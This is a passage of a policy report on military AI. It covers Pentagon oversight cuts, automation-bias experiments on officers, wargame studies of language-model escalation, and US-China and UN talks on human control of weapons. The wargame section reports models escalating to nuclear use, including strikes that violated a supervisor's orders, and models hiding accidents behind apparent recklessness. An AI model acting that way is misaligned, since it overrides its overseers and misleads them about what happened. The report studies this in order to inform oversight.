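| Responsible AI council stopped meeting | Late 2024 | Other priorities, including AI guidance | None |
| Responsible AI posts stayed empty | After 2023 | Reorganisation | None |
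| Test office lost half its staff | May 2025 | Redundant work, cost and slow delivery | Indirect, through speed |
| Civilian-harm programme shrank | Early 2025 | A greater focus on fighting power | Indirect at most |
| Board gained power to waive Pentagon test rules | January 2026 | Slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment" | Direct |
| Pentagon banned Claude | February 2026 | Government control over lawful uses | Little |

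The council was supposed to coordinate a 2022 plan, but it stopped meeting while Biden was still president, more than a year before the January 2026 strategy. The strategy can't have caused that lapse, but it may have made the council less likely to start meeting again, since it redefined "Responsible AI" as the use of models free from companies' restrictions.

General workforce cuts are another possible cause. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon lost about 10 percent of its civilian staff in 2025 and did not consistently analyse how this affected its readiness. Cuts across so many offices were probably not meant to win an AI race.

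Competitive pressure is likely to weaken protection for civilians more than tests of whether weapons work, because faulty weapons can lose battles. The cuts to the operational test office, which looks for such faults, don't fit that pattern. The cuts to civilian-harm prevention fit better, but Hegseth probably would have made them without any Chinese AI programme, since he had attacked restrictive rules of engagement in a 2024 book, before he ran the Pentagon.

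Foreign rivalry also had little to do with the ban on Claude. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or a race when announcing it, and both presented the dispute as a question of who commands American forces. Competition among AI companies did make the ban easier to carry out. The war with Iran also made the D.C. Circuit reluctant to interfere with military purchasing.

The effect of competition is clearest in the January rules, which Hegseth linked to an "AI arms race". This is good evidence that belief in a race weakened the rules, but less convincing evidence that it weakened the tests. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the requirements the board has waived.

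Belief in a race can also help officials make cuts they already wanted for other reasons, because a testing budget is harder to defend when colleagues can say that China won't wait. Public records rarely capture this influence, so the table may understate it.

However, this does not easily explain the empty posts. Seven more staff would cost almost nothing compared with the Pentagon's budget request for drones, and hiring them would hardly delay a weapon. If trust speeds adoption, as the 2022 plan argued, even an official concerned only with beating China would have good reason to fill the posts. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that Responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI".

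## Does human judgment hold up when decisions speed up?

Speed can weaken human control in two ways. An officer with little time may approve a software recommendation without checking it. And if both sides rely on fast software, their systems may react to each other before any leader understands what is happening. Researchers have measured over-reliance on automated advice in experiments, though not in combat. The evidence on systems reacting to each other is weaker because it comes from financial markets and simulations.

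### What the flash crash can and can't teach

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 percent below the previous day's close. Regulators later traced the crash to one firm's automated sale of futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, at a time when investors were already nervous. The firm's program sold faster as trading volume rose. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold still more. Each program followed its instructions, but together they produced a result that none of their owners wanted. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading in those contracts for five seconds.

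A military version might begin with a patrol drone whose software treats a radar signal as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The other side's air defences treat the jamming as the start of an attack and shoot the drone down. Missile batteries protecting the first side's aircraft then fire on those air defences. All this could happen before any general or president had heard about the radar signal.

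The military case is worse in some ways. The exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades, but no outside authority can pause two armies, and the damage from an explosion can't be reversed. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn how rival programs behave, whereas American and Chinese AI weapons have never been used against each other.

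Other differences make a chain reaction less likely. Trading programs all respond to the same prices within fractions of a second, while most weapons take minutes or hours to arrive. Armed forces also usually require a person to approve an attack. The comparison with trading fits best in missile defence, jamming and cyber operations, where people have handed over some decisions because humans are too slow to make them. Elsewhere, a person who has to approve the next step can stop the chain, provided they do more than accept the system's recommendation.

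### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines when people accept such recommendations. The study tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

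Participants with middling knowledge of AI relied on it most. They had an estimated 25 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least about AI and 16 percent for those who knew most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident about a technology, but these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants were also more willing to follow an AI that was still being tested than a human analyst who was also still being tested, which is worrying for any military that fields software early.

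Soldiers may behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9 percent. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

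The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. With five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with advice in total, and the paper counts 516 trials.

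Operators can make deadly mistakes by rejecting an automated system's correct advice or by relying on the system too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Overreliance contributed to two accidents with American Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faulty automated identification and partly to the operators' habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

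The West Point results don't prove that military training protects people from automation bias, because the cadets were volunteers, mostly men, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Neither experiment isolates the effect of speed. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft. The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza were longer than the experiments allowed, but they required a far more complicated judgment.

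### Getting people to check

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for reducing over-reliance get users to question a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Making the analyst open the original image and confirm what it shows may therefore do more good than putting a paragraph of reasons beside a proposed target.

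People may also rely more on advice when they see it before forming their own judgment. Participants in both experiments had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven may first see an object after software has drawn a box around it. The experiments could therefore understate over-reliance in real work. Requiring analysts to record their own judgment first would be an easy precaution, but neither experiment compared the two orders.

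An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch half the errors, so errors get through in 5 percent of cases. A more accurate version is wrong in only 4 percent of cases, but its users have relaxed and catch one error in ten, so errors get through in 3.6 percent. The new version is still safer, but by much less than its accuracy suggests.

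Airports test whether security staff are paying attention by occasionally showing images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens. A targeting headquarters could similarly insert false target nominations into its software during training and count how many its officers catch. This would also show commanders which officers were approving everything.

Training may help, and so may practice at the task. In the nine-country study, each additional correct answer in the practice rounds lowered the chance of changing an answer after AI advice by about one percentage point. Because the advice was sometimes right, that could mean less over-reliance or just more confidence.

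Workload is harder to fix. People relied more on advice in difficult cases, so giving officers fewer cases and more time for each should help, though neither experiment varied the number of cases. It would also sacrifice some of the speed the software was meant to provide. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a headquarters orders its staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, however careful its officers are.

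### Models told that their choices were real

Over-reliance would be more dangerous if the software tended to recommend escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this with five language models. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model 10 times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations. They told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that it was a simulation.

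All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. The countries they controlled built up their forces even when nobody had attacked them. Nuclear attacks were rare for four of the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The rate was about 7 percent for the fifth, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training that its maker did not offer to the public.

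All of these models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning ability did not reduce the risk.

Instructions can greatly change the results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, running each version 10 times. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict such models in national security work.

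A test of one model can't support so broad a conclusion. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well. A different 50 words could probably make a model more aggressive, if 50 words can make it less so.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played under instructions to imitate teams of human players, with 80 games for each set-up. The president's instructions were, in order of priority, to protect American troops, protect the carrier group and avoid escalation.

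GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models imitated the experts less closely. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon to find targets. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. A leader who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would probably hear little real disagreement.

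### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested much newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

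At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets near the fighting, in 95 percent of games. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
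| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear move or threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline limited the number of turns but left the model as much time to think on each one, so the difference came from how Payne described the situation and not from hurried reasoning. The deadline may not account for all of the difference, since the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

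Some of those scenarios encouraged nuclear use. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In all the games, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory and the other side lost it. Nuclear use was also common in scenarios without such instructions, so the instructions can't fully explain it. Still, the 95 percent figure measures how models play a game that rewards escalation, and a government's adviser would not normally be given such rules.

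Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one case, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes it described as "strictly limited", and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. After their own accidents, models sometimes tried to gain an advantage from looking reckless instead of explaining what had happened.

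This usefully illustrates how a small error can become a catastrophe when both sides are already close to one. It is not evidence of how often real systems would fail, because Payne chose the probabilities.

### Asking the same question five times

The best check on these results is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models 151 expert-written situations, half of them about escalation, and asked what a named country should do. They turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger it faced. Each model answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

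Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was included in both this test and Payne's, so the choice of models can't account for all of the difference in results.

Part of the gap arises because the benchmark counts single answers, while Payne's tournament counts whole games. An average game lasted about 16 turns, with two leaders each making a choice per turn. If every choice had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. A low risk per choice can therefore become a high risk over a long crisis. The rest of the gap up to 95 percent probably comes from the rules of Payne's game and from opponents provoking each other, neither of which the benchmark includes.

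The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who disliked the first answer could ask again and might get the opposite advice. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't show that a model is safe.

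The country affected the models' answers more than the added warnings did. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. Language can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a board game in which launching was always the winning move and changed only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

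Companies have since released newer models than any of these, and comparable results for them don't appear to be public.

### From a simulated leader to an officer's screen

None of these experiments tested a system that an army has fielded. Answering an officer's questions in Maven is very different from running a country in a nuclear crisis, and a model that misjudges when to threaten war may still be good at searching a database. Military versions also have their own instructions, documents and tools, which Jensen and colleagues warn could change a model's behaviour in either direction.

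Human players also escalate in wargames. Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon exercise, ended in a large-scale simulated nuclear war. Rivera and colleagues say that people in games like theirs tend to be more cautious than the models were, but they ran no games with human players. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison either, so it is unclear whether threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of these situations is more or less than experts would recommend.

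The danger would arise if a model gave escalatory advice and an official in a hurry accepted it. The experiments on people tested them on aircraft silhouettes, where there is a right answer, and the experiments on models involved no people. A more useful study would give officers a crisis, a deadline and a language model's advice, and compare their decisions with those of officers who had no model. Until someone publishes one, the simulations are a good reason to test models before using them for strategic advice, but they don't show that current military software is pushing anyone towards war.

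### Could AI give leaders more time to think?

Faster software can give people more time to decide. Suppose a warning arrives 30 minutes before missiles would land and analysts need 20 minutes to check it. The president then has 10 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the check to five minutes would give the president 25 minutes.

The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for this argument. In October 1962, spy-plane photographs revealed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Moscow did not yet know that Washington had seen them. President Kennedy and his advisers therefore had almost a week to argue in private before he announced a blockade. Payne notes that the recorded meetings during the crisis came to 43 hours. Software that spotted the missiles a few days earlier would have given Kennedy and his advisers more time to deliberate.

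In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only minutes to assess a satellite system's warning that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm without confirmation from any other source. A program that quickly checked the warning against other sensors would have helped him, but one that recommended a response might only have added to the pressure.

Whether human judgment holds up at speed depends on the task. Elbaum and Panter, who favour using language models for strategy, acknowledge that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down and see the situation as their opponent does. AI can help leaders gather and check information faster without shortening the discussion that follows.

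But the time saved helps judgment only if leaders use it to deliberate. Commanders may use it to attack more targets instead, as the tempo of the Iran war suggests. A rival can also take it away. If the rival's own software let it prepare an attack so quickly that the warning came only 15 minutes ahead, the president in the example would be back to 10 minutes. None of these experiments tested what leaders do with the extra time. Researchers could do so by giving two groups the same crisis, one of them with faster analysis, and recording how long each group deliberates before it acts.

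## What limits have the rivals accepted?

The United States and China have put only one clear limit on military AI in writing, which is that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their other understandings are promises to keep talking, or spoken agreements that one side has described. Israel has no part in those talks and has mostly opposed or stayed out of wider agreements.

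### Human control of nuclear weapons

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, the White House said both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed this, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

The subject had come up a year earlier, when the two leaders agreed in California to hold government talks on AI and resume high-level military contacts (SpaceWar's *Xi, Biden agree to restart high-level military-to-military talks* (2023)). Experts then saw nuclear command as the easiest place to start, and one said, "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree" (Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023)).

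Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). That made it easy for the two governments to promise not to do so, but a later leader who automated the launch decision would now be breaking a published promise.

The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead to it. Software could report incoming missiles, recommend a response and give the president two minutes to accept it without breaking the promise, because a human would still make the decision. People sometimes read more into the statement. At a Brookings (2025) event, one speaker credited the two presidents with agreeing to put in place "a safe system", but neither government had described any system.

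### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in September 2026. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two sides can continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. How much the channel helps their armed forces will depend on whether it covers military incidents and whether someone with authority answers.

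Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Those are two different limits. A drone that picks out a boat and sinks it without human approval breaks the first limit but perhaps not the second, because sinking one boat is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it clearly covers a commander who launches 1,000 autonomous drones at a fleet. If Bessent's first version were American policy, the Pentagon would have to tighten Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and the Pentagon has announced no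 such change.

No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. China's account uses only the general phrase that AI should stay "always under human control". American diplomats at a UN conference that week claimed less than Bessent had, saying that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

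Bessent's account of the conversation may well be accurate, but he doesn't run the armed forces, and he was presenting the agreement as a major achievement of the trip. The two leaders could put the agreement in writing when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A global agreement looks less likely, because Trump rejected worldwide AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

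### Declarations and votes

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise to have lawyers review AI weapons, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators to recognise automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to switch them off. The February version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final one left this out.

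The declaration has no inspections or penalties. It closely resembles the ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, so accepting it required little change from Washington at the time. It is less compatible with the emphasis on speed in Hegseth's January 2026 memo.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states endorsed a short call for responsible use. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "Blueprint for Action", which the United States endorsed but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries, not including the United States or China, signed a declaration on human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing.

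The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to Breaking Defense. A follow-up a year later won the support of 161 states and urged diplomats to finish their work quickly, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. A third passed in November 2025 by 156 votes to five. The resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show how positions have moved.

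| Text or vote | United States | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join | Does not appear to have joined |
| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse |
| UN committee vote, November 2023 | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| UN committee vote, November 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Binding rules at Geneva, November 2026 | Opposed | Open to a new protocol | Opposed |

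The United States has changed its position the most. In 2023 it wrote rules for other countries to join, but two years later it voted with Russia against a resolution much like one it had supported. China has been more consistent, endorsing general principles and avoiding most specific ones.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Diplomats have discussed binding rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group had until 2026 and did not have to decide whether the instrument would be binding.

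It met that deadline. The chair told a later United Nations meeting that the experts had adopted their report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but adds that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

The parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do next. Fifty states, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty by the end of that year. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

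In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how negotiators weakened the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer contained a promise of a treaty, but states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

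The conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The accord might not be legally binding, and any party can block it because the CCW works by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames Washington as well as Moscow. Diplomats gave the Guardian a somewhat different account, saying that Russia stalled deliberately while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. But the Americans had proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the binding approach that nearly 100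 countries supported.

Even a strong treaty would have left out most of the software described in this report. The talks covered only autonomous weapons, so new rules probably wouldn't apply to decision aids such as the Gospel, Lavender and Maven.

### China's very small ban

China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. The expert group's working definition covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). According to Breaking Defense, China's definition covers only weapons that have no human oversight and cannot be shut down once they are running. A 2018 Chinese paper also described such weapons as killing indiscriminately and teaching themselves to do things their makers never expected.

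The expert group would call a drone that hunts for tanks in a set area for an hour an autonomous weapon, but China would not if the operator could recall it. The same is true of a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode. China's definition would cover a drone that ignores every order and attacks whoever it finds, but hardly any commander would want one, since it might attack his own troops.

Many of the states that want a treaty would prohibit some of the autonomous weapons within the broader definition and regulate the rest. The ICRC has also argued for this approach since 2021. It would ban weapons whose effects users can't predict and those that target people. It would limit what types of target the others can attack, and where and for how long they can operate. In August 2026 it published a paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

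China has since suggested regulating "acceptable" autonomous weapons as well as banning "unacceptable" ones, so its position could become more demanding. But it has not explained which weapons it would give up, so it is largely unclear how the protocol it supports would change the PLA. China could vote for a ban while the PLA keeps buying the drones that most other countries have in mind when they discuss one.

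### Why inspectors can't count software

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors could count physical objects. New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, when it could check how many warheads a missile carried. A state that wanted to cheat had to build and hide large equipment.

Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every drone strike. Inspectors visit a base and watch an operator press "approve" before a drone fires. An engineer could remove that step with a software update an hour after they leave, and the drone would look the same. Even if the inspectors took away a copy of the code, they couldn't tell what was running on the thousands of drones they hadn't seen. The host country would also hesitate to give them the code, because a rival could use it to find ways to deceive the drone.

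Evidence from battle is ambiguous too. A drone that keeps attacking after an enemy jams its radio may be choosing its own targets, or a pilot may be steering it through a fibre-optic cable. Large attacks provide clearer evidence. If 500 drones hit 500 targets in one minute and the attacker has ten operators, each operator would have had to approve a strike every 1.2 seconds. That practically rules out individual approval during the attack, though officers could have chosen the targets beforehand.

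Digital records might help a little. Each day, a military could run its log of approvals through a program that turns any file into a short code, and give the code to its rival. Changing a single character in the log would produce a different code. If the two sides later disputed a strike, the military could hand over that day's log, and its rival could confirm that nobody had altered it since. But this wouldn't show that the log was accurate when it was written, or that the officer named in it had looked at the target.

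### Four limits that need little inspection

A state gains by cheating if the advantage is worth more than the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. If exposure would mean a loss of 50 and cheating is worth 10, inspectors need at least a 20 percent chance of catching it, but if cheating is worth only 1, 2 percent is enough. While software remains hard to inspect, the most promising limits are those a state would gain little by breaking.

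**An incident hotline** would let a government call to explain that its patrol drone had jammed the other side's radar because of a malfunction and was on its way home. A dishonest government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, which might delay retaliation for an hour or two. But the other side would soon notice if more drones followed, and would be less likely to believe the next call. A more likely problem is that nobody answers. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

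In 2014 the United States and China agreed to notify each other of major military activities such as exercises (PACOM, *US, China Agree on Military Protocols*, 2014). They could extend this to large trials of autonomous boats or drones, giving the date and area so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. A state that concealed a trial would keep a capability secret for longer. Satellites and patrol aircraft would probably spot 200 boats at sea, but they would miss a simulation or a software test in a hangar. Since a notice needn't reveal how well the system performed, a state would give away fairly little by being honest.

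**No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons.** Cheating on this limit would be nearly impossible to detect, because outsiders can't look inside a command bunker. A government might have reason to cheat even though a secret automatic response can't deter anyone. In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and Moscow fell silent. One explanation is that it let Soviet leaders wait out a doubtful warning, confident that someone would retaliate if they died. China, which fears for its smaller arsenal, could feel a similar temptation. The main restraint is the risk that a false alarm could start a nuclear war the government never chose, and even Perimeter left the last step to people.

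**Shared testing methods.** The two militaries could exchange ways of measuring how often software misidentifies a vehicle, or how often officers approve a false target planted to test them. They would keep the results, code and test images secret, because a rival could use them to find weak points. In the early 1960s, American officials deliberately let the Soviet Union know about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because they believed safer Soviet weapons made Americans safer. A state could cheat by offering a useless method, but the recipient would find out by trying it. Neither side could see whether the other used the methods it received. The United States may already have methods to share, since Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered standard test methods.

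### If the other side won't comply

One objection to limits is that they restrain only the states that keep them. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about limiting autonomous weapons must now pursue a treaty outside the CCW, where Russia can't veto it. States did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that such agreements can take as little as 15 months.

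But the United States, China, Russia and Israel never joined either treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which was free to use mines. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the members most exposed to attack could also leave when they thought they most needed the weapons.

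Some restraints are worth keeping whatever the rival does. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which foreign governments failed to uncover for years. Yet this cheating gave the United States little reason to regret Nixon's decision, because germs are hard to aim and can spread back to the side that released them, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack.

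Several limits on military AI benefit the military that adopts them, even if its enemy doesn't. These include being able to switch off a malfunctioning drone, testing systems to prevent attacks on friendly troops, and requiring human approval for a nuclear launch in case the alarm is false.

The case for unilateral restraint is much weaker when restraint creates a disadvantage in battle. If China let its drones choose targets while jammed and the United States required a person to approve each strike, American drones would stop attacking whenever they lost contact, and Chinese drones would continue. The United States might accept that disadvantage for legal or moral reasons, but it would want to know that China had accepted the same limit, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to check.
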